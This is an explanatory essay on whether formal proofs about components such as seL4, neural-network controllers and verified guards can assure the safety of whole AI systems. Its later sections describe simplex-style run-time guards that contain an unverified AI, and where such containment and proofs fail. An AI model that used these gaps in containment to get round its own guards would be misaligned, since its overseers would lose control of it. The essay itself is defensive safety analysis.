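# Complete and bounded AI safety assurance: can formal guarantees on task-specific subsystems secure the whole?

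## What is the difference between complete and bounded safety assurance?

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system will not cause harm. Engineers have practised it for decades on aircraft, reactors and medical devices. Some researchers now want to apply its strictest method, mathematical proof, to artificial intelligence. Critics reply that harm comes from whole systems of machines and people, and that a proof about one part cannot cover the whole. Much of the dispute is about exactly what someone has proved.

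Suppose an engineer at a waterworks proves that the program controlling one pump never overfills the tank it feeds. This proof covers one machine and one kind of event. The manager would like to tell the town that the waterworks harms nobody, but that claim also involves the chemistry of the water, the age of the pipes, the staff, the budget and the river downstream.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, illustrates the difference between bounded and complete assurance, because no proof about the pumps would have prevented it. In April 2014 the city stopped buying its water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. The river water was far more corrosive, and nobody put the federally required corrosion control in place, according to *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual*, a laboratory study of the episode. Lead leached from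 the plumbing and chlorine levels fell. Over two summers the surrounding county recorded 91 cases of Legionnaires' disease, a bacterial pneumonia, and 12 deaths, compared with 6 to 13 cases a year and no deaths in the previous five years.

Bounded assurance, which the engineer has, is justified confidence that a stated component or task has a stated property under stated assumptions. Complete assurance, which the manager wants, is justified confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm by any route, in any setting it may encounter.

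The literature has no settled names for either. The closest thing to an official vocabulary is the final draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim, in the standard's sense, is a true-or-false statement that some well-defined property stays within limits, for a given time and under given conditions. On that definition all assurance is bounded, and complete assurance looks like a claim from which somebody has struck out the conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) comes nearer to a name with its "constrained claims". One of its examples is an AI system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed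 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.)

### What goes into a proof

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose the tank is 4 metres high and starts nearly empty. The controller reads a level sensor once a minute and switches the pump off if the reading is 3.80 metres or more. The sensor errs by at most 5 centimetres. The pump raises the water by at most 3 centimetres a minute and stops within a minute of the command.

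So whenever the controller lets the pump run, the true level is below 3.85 metres, and by the next check it is below 3.88. If the controller then switches the pump off, the water may rise another 3 centimetres before the pump stops, to just under 3.91. The water therefore never reaches the rim, whatever sequence of readings the sensor produces.

The controller is a component, a part with its own interface, which here takes in a reading and puts out a command. The system is all the parts together with the people, organisations and surroundings they affect, including the town. "The level never exceeds 4 metres" is the specification, a precise statement of what must always or never happen. The rule about how fast the water rises is a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the controller's actions. The proof also rests on assumptions that it does not establish: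 that the sensor is as accurate as its maker promised, that nothing else fills the tank, and that the rim is 4 metres high all the way round. Formal verification is a proof of this kind, usually checked by computer, that a model of a program or machine satisfies a specification. The result is always conditional. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay, gives the example of verifying that a car will not crash in a given situation if Newton's laws are correct, without verifying the laws themselves.

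Assumptions of this sort failed at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a reservoir on a mountain ridge. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) found that the tubes holding the level sensors had come loose, so the sensors read low. The operator knew this, and ten weeks before the accident it had reset the pumps to stop at a reading two feet lower than usual as a precaution. Two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps on contact with water, but the wall had settled over the years, and its lowest point was below the probes. On 14 December 2005 the reservoir overflowed, the embankment gave way, and all the water was gone within 25 minutes.

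Somebody had also changed the program so that the pumps stopped only when both probes were wet, instead of when either one was. A proof against the specification "stop when either probe is wet" would have caught that change, but it would not have corrected the position of the probes.

Testing, by contrast, shows only how the controller behaved in the cases that came up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, so one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is fairly weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean run, and it would take about three million clean miles to reduce that chance to 5%. The inference also holds only within the same operating domain, meaning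 the places, tasks, users and inputs for which somebody has argued that the system is safe. The paper points out that if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, the earlier miles may provide little evidence of safety.

Proof does not have this sampling problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but adds that the methods of the time could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting held for the US National Science Foundation, notes that probabilistic guarantees, a middle ground, are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

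### "Complete" and "sound" in logic

In logic and software verification, "complete" has a different meaning. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the definitions for neural networks, where a verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it certifies every true one.

The tank shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. The pump raises the water by at most 3 centimetres a minute, but suppose the verifier uses a cautious overestimate of 10. Its worst case is now 3.85 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 4.05 metres, which is over the rim, so it cannot certify the controller, even though the real tank never overflows. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, calls this a "don't know" state. Engineers accept it because exact methods become too slow on large networks, and because wrongly withholding a certificate is a much less serious mistake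 than wrongly granting one. But even a verifier that was both sound and complete about overflow would do nothing about the lead in Flint's water, because completeness in the logician's sense applies only to the property under test. Complete assurance is not limited to that property.

A world model can also be called "sound" if its errors are on the safe side. A model that overstates the pump's speed is inaccurate but sound in this sense, whereas one that understates it could lead a verifier to certify a tank that overflows. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on this difference when it argues that the main task is not to build a maximally precise or complete model of the world. The draft standard uses "sound" in the philosopher's sense, in which an argument is sound only if its reasoning is valid and all its premises are true. By that definition, a flawless proof about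 the Taum Sauk pumps that assumed accurate sensors would have been valid but unsound.

### Safety and reliability

Safety engineers often argue that reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thickening the walls of a tank of flammable gas makes it more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas as the pressure rises may do more for safety, even with thinner walls.

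The pump controller can meet its specification and still leave the town without water. If the specification requires only that the tank never overflows, a program that never switches the pump on satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. In formal methods, "the tank never overflows" is a safety property (something bad never happens), while "the tank is eventually refilled" is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" more broadly, for whatever requirements on an AI's behaviour matter most.

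Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, urges AI developers to draw the same distinction. She argues that safety engineers should ask what harm a system may do when it meets its specification as well as when it falls short. In one of her examples, a self-driving car has a functional requirement to move into the right lane for its next turn. It also has a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The safety requirement comes from considering who might get hurt while the car does its job properly. For the same reason, Khlaaf objects to equating safety with "alignment", the effort to make AI act in line with human values and intentions. On her account, alignment describes what the makers want from the system, and a system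 that does exactly that can still harm others.

How much harm a safety analysis can find depends on where it draws the boundary of the system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey backed by some thirty governments, for defining the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. That boundary leaves out remedies such as staff training, operating protocols or an outright ban. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw a much wider boundary that includes procurement, review procedures and commercial incentives. The wider boundary is better suited to judging whether anybody gets hurt, but it is much harder to express mathematically.

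### Safe against what?

David Manheim's essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that calling a system safe is meaningless without requirements it could fail to meet. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, over a certain time and within a certain temperature range, so the rod can pass or fail. Manheim argues that nobody has written comparable requirements for what a large language model must and must not do, or where people may and may not use it. Without them, the model cannot fail, so it cannot pass either.

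Readers of the essay objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not a standard for rods exists, and that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without a standard for bears. Manheim agreed that things can be safe or unsafe without our knowing it, and said his complaint was about people who assert that a system is safe but have no idea what they would count as unsafe. Another reader said that nobody needs a specification to see that a machine which kills 99% of life on earth is unsafe. Manheim accepted this too, because even an informal criterion gives the claim some content.

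The title, then, overstates the case, as he more or less conceded when he offered a longer and clumsier replacement. The narrower version survives, and it is the one that matters for assurance, because assurance requires justified confidence that a system is safe, not just that the system is in fact safe. It also shows why complete assurance is difficult. People understand "The waterworks harms nobody" well enough to recognise most violations after they happen, but a proof needs a list of what counts as harm beforehand. Builders have gone a long way towards such a list for houses, including radon levels and the placing of fire exits. One commenter observed that for an AI that handles the whole of human language, the list would have to cover every type of harm.

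### Three claims that people run together

Hardly anybody denies the mildest claim in this debate, that bounded guarantees are useful. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, reported in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that he and his collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal, and people who don't share his wider hopes can want that done too. Kroll and colleagues, among the sharper critics of component-level thinking, still say that checking components is necessary.

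A much stronger claim is that bounded guarantees can add up to a safe system. Its most ambitious defenders are Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their "guaranteed safe AI" would pair an AI with a world model broad enough to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though they grant that technical solutions will not be enough unless the world adopts them. Kroll and colleagues reject the claim, and so does Khlaaf where the guarantees concern only the reliability of parts. Harvard's *ai safety category error* (2026) summarises a blog post by Jeffrey Snover, who thinks that people who talk about "AI safety" mistake a component for a system.

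A further claim, about policy, is that people should build only AI that bounded assurance can cover. *Bounded AI might be viable* explores a version of this, looking for a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities that avoids the combinations most likely to end in catastrophe. Manheim comes close when he writes that a model is unsafe if it is released without a clear statement of what it is safe for and a check that it meets a relevant standard.

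Accepting one of these claims does not settle the others. Someone who believes that guarantees on subsystems can secure the whole may see no reason to limit AI, because even a very general AI might be safe to use behind a guard, a small trusted component that lets an action through only if it passes a check. Someone who doubts that guarantees combine this way may want limits even more, or may think them irrelevant because a world full of narrow, verified machines can still do a great deal of harm.

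## What does a proof about one component guarantee?

The best-known proof about a working piece of software is about seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which programs may use the processor and memory. A microkernel contains only the parts of a kernel that must run with full privileges. Everything else on the machine depends on it, so one fault in it can defeat precautions anywhere else. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian laboratory later renamed Data61, finished the main proof in 2009 and have extended it since.

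### How the seL4 proof works

The team began with an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation may do, but not how. In the original version, the specification of the scheduler (the part that chooses which program runs next) took only a few lines and allowed the kernel to pick any program that was ready to run, or none. The C code, by contrast, keeps the waiting programs in queues by priority and takes the first one from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty.

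A technique called refinement connects the two. The team treated the specification and the code as two machines that move from state to state, and defined a relation R that holds when a state s of the specification matches a state t of the code. It then proved that matching states stay matched:

If R(s, t) holds and the code can step from t to t′, then the specification can step from s to some s′ such that R(s′, t′) holds.

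By induction, the specification allows whatever the code does over any number of steps. So any rule that holds for every run of the specification also holds for every run of the code.

The team had to prove that the scheduler's C code always picks a program that is ready to run. This is true only if the queues never contain a program that isn't ready, so the team also had to prove that no other kernel operation puts one there. A fact that holds before and after every operation, such as the queues containing only ready programs, is called an invariant, and proving invariants takes up much of the work.

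*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reproduces a small example from the seL4 kernel. In seL4, a program may use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a token called a capability. The theorem is that if all the kernel's objects are valid before two capabilities swap places, they are all valid afterwards. The human proof replaces "swap" with its definition, works backwards from the desired result to what must hold beforehand, and uses an earlier lemma about storing a single capability. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL then confirms each step.

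The whole proof runs to about 480,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of C. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and work on the tools took nine more. The verified kernel was only slightly slower than a comparable unverified one at its most important operation, passing a message between programs, which took 227 processor cycles instead of 206.

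The theorem rules out whole classes of error in the C code, such as writing past the end of a buffer or following an invalid pointer. The team later proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, and that an engineer can configure it to keep programs in separate compartments. The team did not prove that the specification is what users want. The seL4 project's overview warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover.

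### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct, according to *seL4*, the team's first full account. For some processors, the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct, because automatic tools now check that the binary code matches the C. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions.

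On ARM processors, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly and some 1,200 lines of kernel startup code remain unproved. The guarantee also requires the hardware to behave as the formal model predicts, which it will not do if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do, must be absent or behave correctly, because they could overwrite the kernel. Keeping the guarantee with these devices attached requires verifying their drivers too.

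The proof that secrets do not leak has a further gap because it covers only the channels in the hardware model, and the team knows that this model omits some. For example, the proof does not rule out one program learning another's secret by timing an operation.

The team argues that assumptions are "not limitations or problems", because a reviewer can focus on a few specific items instead of reading thousands of lines of code. This does make reviewing easier, but an attacker can read the same list of assumptions, and a proof doesn't protect against an attack on something it assumes.

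### A test against attackers

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this kind of proof against people paid to break in. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. The account by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards comes from insiders, since each of them managed the programme at some point.

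At the start of the programme, a "Red Team" of professional attackers had six weeks with the original vehicles, the documentation and the source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was in flight, they commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the whole vehicle: the software never misuses memory, it discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. They did not prove that all of the code was correct, which the seL4 team had done for its kernel. The Red Team had another six weeks with the source code and failed to break in by radio.

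In the next, harder test, the researchers added unverified software, a camera application running on Linux, to the computer that handled communications and flight plans. They used seL4 to separate it from the critical software, then gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if the team had already broken in. During a flight, the Red Team destroyed the camera application but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flying. The Little Bird also withstood attack. Fisher and colleagues conclude that engineers need not verify everything on board if the verified parts can contain the rest.

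This is good evidence for containment, but the rules of the test shaped the result. The Red Team could not touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, which the programme assumed to be correct. One team's failure in six weeks also does not show that a better team would fail. The proof did not cover jamming, because the third property applies only to messages that arrive. Somebody with stolen credentials could have flown the quadcopter into a wall without violating any of the proved properties. A later phase added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area.

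### Where the faults in verified software were

Other researchers have looked for faults in software that already had proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the outputs. If the results differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

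Over three years, researchers reported 325 bugs to compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose author, Xavier Leroy, had proved that its output behaves as the source program requires. Some of CompCert's bugs were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not then cover. Others came from the model of the hardware. On one type of processor, CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because the model did not include that limit.

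After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which Leroy had verified. It found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested. Leroy's team later fixed CompCert's front end and verified it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 faults in three research systems (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers found the faults by reading the code and testing it. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the users' programs, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the faults crashed servers or returned wrong answers to users. The researchers found no errors in the protocols, which are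 hard to get right and which the proofs covered.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a recent experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a file-compression program. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The attacking agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

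It did find two faults elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive headers had no theorems, and a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data made it run out of memory and crash. The more serious fault was in every version of Lean 4, in the runtime, which is the C++ code underneath every Lean program. When a program requested a buffer close to the largest size a 64-bit number can hold, an addition wrapped round to a small number, and the runtime set aside only about 23 bytes for far more data.

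In all three cases, the faults lay in the specification, in the unverified code around the proof, or in the tools and models underneath it. These cases don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose a handful of systems and searched them in different ways, but they do suggest where a tester should look first. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a tool that tests only the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 faults they had found.

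One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. This requires little, because a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy it, just as a pump that never runs would satisfy the rule against overflow. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip made itself, and an attacker would send files made some other way.

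### Proofs about neural networks

Neural networks raise another difficulty, because nobody wrote their behaviour line by line. The classic example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then compressed the table into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

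*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One was that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice. The proof covered every combination of input values in the stated range, whereas testing could only sample them.

Each network has 300 units that pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once we fix which units pass their number on and which output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and a computer can easily check the property. But there are 2^300 possible combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to try one by one. Reluplex delayed the choice for each unit until the calculation forced it, and skipped most of the combinations. It proved most of the properties on the networks it examined, found inputs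 that violated others, and in some cases ran out of time.

Even the successful proofs covered only the advice. Proving that a drone never hits anything would also require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice is given and of how accurate the sensors are.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in that year's annual contest for these tools, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The 2026 competition again compared tools by speed and by how well they scale, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Since 2022, the competition's problems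 have also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The largest openly available language models have over a trillion.

The properties that verifiers prove about larger networks are also usually weaker. For an image classifier, the standard property is local robustness. Given an image x that the network labels correctly and a small number ε, the verifier tries to prove that every image x′ whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most ε gets the same label. The proof covers only x and these nearby images. Proving that the network recognises pedestrians would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. For controllers, verifiers can sometimes prove more, for example that a simulated quadrotor returns to a stable position from any starting point in a given region.

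"This system never deceives anyone" is much harder to state than any of these. The ACAS Xu property has the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this inequality", and both halves refer to numbers that the network takes in or puts out. Deception, on most accounts, involves what is true, what the system represents as true, and what the listener comes to believe. The truth and the listener's beliefs are outside the network. The system's own representation of the truth is somewhere inside it, but researchers cannot yet identify that representation reliably enough to prove a theorem about it.

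An engineer could prove a substitute for "the system never misleads people", such as that it never outputs a sentence that contradicts a given database. The system could still mislead people by choosing which true sentences to show them. A faster verifier would not help, because the engineer has no formal statement of "never misleads people" to verify.

Asking a language model to write the formal statement has not solved the problem either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from English into formal logic usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation would give false assurance.

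### How AI has cut the cost of proof

For conventional software, where people can often write down the statement to be proved, the main obstacle used to be labour. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2006 that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would change the economics of formal verification. He argued that language models' tendency to make things up matters little in a proof, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid step and the model can try again.

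The forecast came true within a year. As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two general reasoning models failed on the three-step seL4 theorem about swapping capabilities. By September, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) described agents that had proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption code, in 125,000 lines. In November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reported that a team of agents had translated CompCert and its proofs from Rocq, an older proof system, to Lean in six weeks. The original work took three person-years, although translating a proof is easier than writing it the first time.

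*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. It covered 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests. The researchers turned each test into a claim that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

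*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, 375 times the length of the seL4 proof. The work took a few weeks. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, says that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. It adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. However, length is a poor measure of achievement, because AI-written proofs tend to be wordier than human ones, and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than "does only what the specification allows".

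EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the other limits. The proofs cover 239 chosen entry points, not every function in the libraries. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors, with fixed memory and a mathematical model in place of real Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, where the compiled program is different and would need its own proof. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing would also pass.

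Other groups are working on those processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of one Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Google DeepMind verified part of Signal, the messaging app that Tegmark's group had also set out to verify. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports more than three million lines of AI-written proof, which extends to the machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a total of about 6.5 million lines and says the work took four weeks. It adds that the proof covers a small test program for setting up one-to-one chats and exchanging messages, but not key generation.

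### Why cheap proofs make specifications matter more

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In *CompCert4Lean*, for example, if an agent translates a theorem wrongly into Lean, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Somebody still has to read the statements, and making proofs easier to produce does not reduce the amount of reading. In the Signal project, the result depends on about 26,000 lines of security definitions and descriptions of how the processor behaves. This is a tiny fraction of the proof, but more than twice as long as the C code of seL4.

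Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells help with these tasks, but the earlier studies of faults support their argument. If agents can prove almost any true statement about a program, nearly all the remaining risk lies where Yang's and Fonseca's teams found bugs.

Keles (2026) adds a social reason in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. When a proof took years, readers could assume that the property proved was not trivial, and other experts reviewed the result and built on it. Now that anyone can produce a machine-checked proof in an afternoon, the label "formally verified" carries much less information. Keles wants people to stop using the label and state which properties they have proved of which program. Bhargavan (2026), who works on verified encryption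 software, likewise recommends in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* stating what was verified, against which specification and on what assumptions.

Engineers can also reduce what they have to trust by proving results about the compiled program instead of the source code, as Zellic and Anthropic both did. A faulty compiler then cannot undermine the proof. Keles points out that engineers still have to check the models of the processor and of Linux.

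Researchers can also test the specification itself. The DeepMind team put two old bugs back into test copies of the Signal program and proved that each one violated a security theorem. If the theorems had still held, the specification would have been too weak to rule out those bugs. The method takes little effort and is convincing, but it works only for kinds of fault that are already known.

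## Can a verified guard make an unverified AI safe for one task?

Researchers can prove only modest things about large neural networks, but much more about small conventional programs. An engineer can therefore leave the AI unverified and put a verified guard between it and the world. The AI proposes actions, and the guard decides which of them take effect. The proof assumes the AI might propose anything, so it holds however the AI works, and engineers don't have to redo it when they replace the model.

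Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two sorting programs: bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to verify, and a fast program that is too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the list's items but not add, delete or change any, then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a human could do the fast program's job.

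Sorting is an unusually favourable case because the answer is easy to check and a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it. A machine in the physical world acts on each command at once, and often nobody can tell beforehand whether the command was correct. Sha's guard therefore applies a weaker test, letting a doubtful command through as long as the machine could still get back to safety afterwards.

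### The simplex architecture

The standard design of this kind is Lui Sha's simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller (here the AI), which performs well but is unverified, and a simpler, more trustworthy backup controller. A switch hands control to the backup whenever the advanced controller proposes an action from which the backup could not recover. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

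Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and contains 90. Every second, the AI chooses how much water to let in during the next second. The backup controller can only shut off the inflow. Shutdown takes one more second, during which 6 litres run in.

A naive guard would check only that the AI's next command doesn't make the tank overflow. It would accept 10 litres, because 90 + 10 = 100. A second later the tank would be full, and even an immediate shutdown would add another 6 litres. A simplex guard counts the shutdown as well. It accepts an inflow of u litres only if

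90 + u + 6 ≤ 100,

so it accepts at most 4. If the AI asks for 4, the level rises to 94. If the guard then has to reject the next command, shutdown takes the level to exactly 100 and nothing spills.

The guard applies the same rule every second, accepting a command only if the level will be at most 94 afterwards. Since the level starts below 94, it never exceeds 94 while the AI is in charge. Shutdown from 94 or below always ends at 100 or below, so the tank never overflows, however long the AI runs and whatever it requests. The condition that the level stays at or below 94 while the AI is in charge is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof.

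Control engineers call such guards run time assurance systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are actually safe. At 97 litres the tank has not overflowed, but it is unsafe because shutdown would take it to 103. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

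The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

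Some guards avoid a full shutdown by changing an unsafe command as little as possible, so if the AI asks for 5 litres when the limit is 4, the guard lets in 4. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a guard for cyber-physical systems (CPS), or machines under computer control, that doesn't require a verified backup controller. Before each command from the AI takes effect, the backup has to supply an escape plan for the guard to check. If the plan fails the check, the guard discards the command and carries out the last plan that passed. The engineer then has to trust only the guard and its model of the machine.

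According to Sha, three things must still be verified: that faults in the AI cannot corrupt the guard or the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the design allows for. The separation seL4 provided on the DARPA quadcopter is one way to meet the first requirement.

A guard doesn't make the AI useful. If the AI always asked for 20 litres, the tank would stay shut down, which is safe but useless, like the pump that never runs. Hobbs and colleagues also say that even with a guard, we still need some confidence that the main controller is safe.

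### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from aircraft and tanks to AI systems in general, including ones that may be too capable for people to trust directly. Their framework pairs the AI with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The AI's "policy" is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and done so far. When the AI has a guard, the policy that matters is the combined policy of the two.

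| Component | Takes in | Gives out | For the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | One or more probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes | The next level, given the present level and the inflow |
| Specification | A policy and a world model | A number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the policy meets the requirement | The probability that the tank never overflows |
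| Verifier | The same policy and world model | A proof, bound or estimate of that number | A proof that the number is 1 |

The system passes if the verifier's result falls within an acceptable range. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally choose this range through collective deliberation. Commercial aviation already has such a threshold. Hobbs and colleagues explain that manufacturers must show that an aircraft meets strict safety requirements under any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours.

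The world model may output several distributions because its makers don't always know which one is right. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle people this way, since nobody can model them both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists the ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models start at level 0, which means no model. Higher levels include black-box simulators, then models audited by human experts, then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At level 5, the highest, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Complete assurance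 would need a level 7 specification. The tank's rule is at level 3 because it is a hand-written specification of one limited property.

Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. The higher levels include three kinds of guarantee:

- A yes-or-no proof establishes that something always or never happens, as with the overflowing tank.
- A proved bound limits a probability. Suppose the valve's maker can show that at most one shutdown in 10,000 lets in more than 6 litres. The chance of an overflow is then at most 1 in 10,000 for each shutdown, and at most 1% over a hundred shutdowns.
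- Convergence in the limit is weaker. A computer might simulate the tank over and over, using a method whose estimate of the risk is certain to approach the true figure if it runs for ever. After any finite time the estimate may still be badly wrong, because some rare combination of events hasn't come up yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore count a convergence guarantee as strong only if it comes with a formula for how much the verifier has yet to cover after a finite run.

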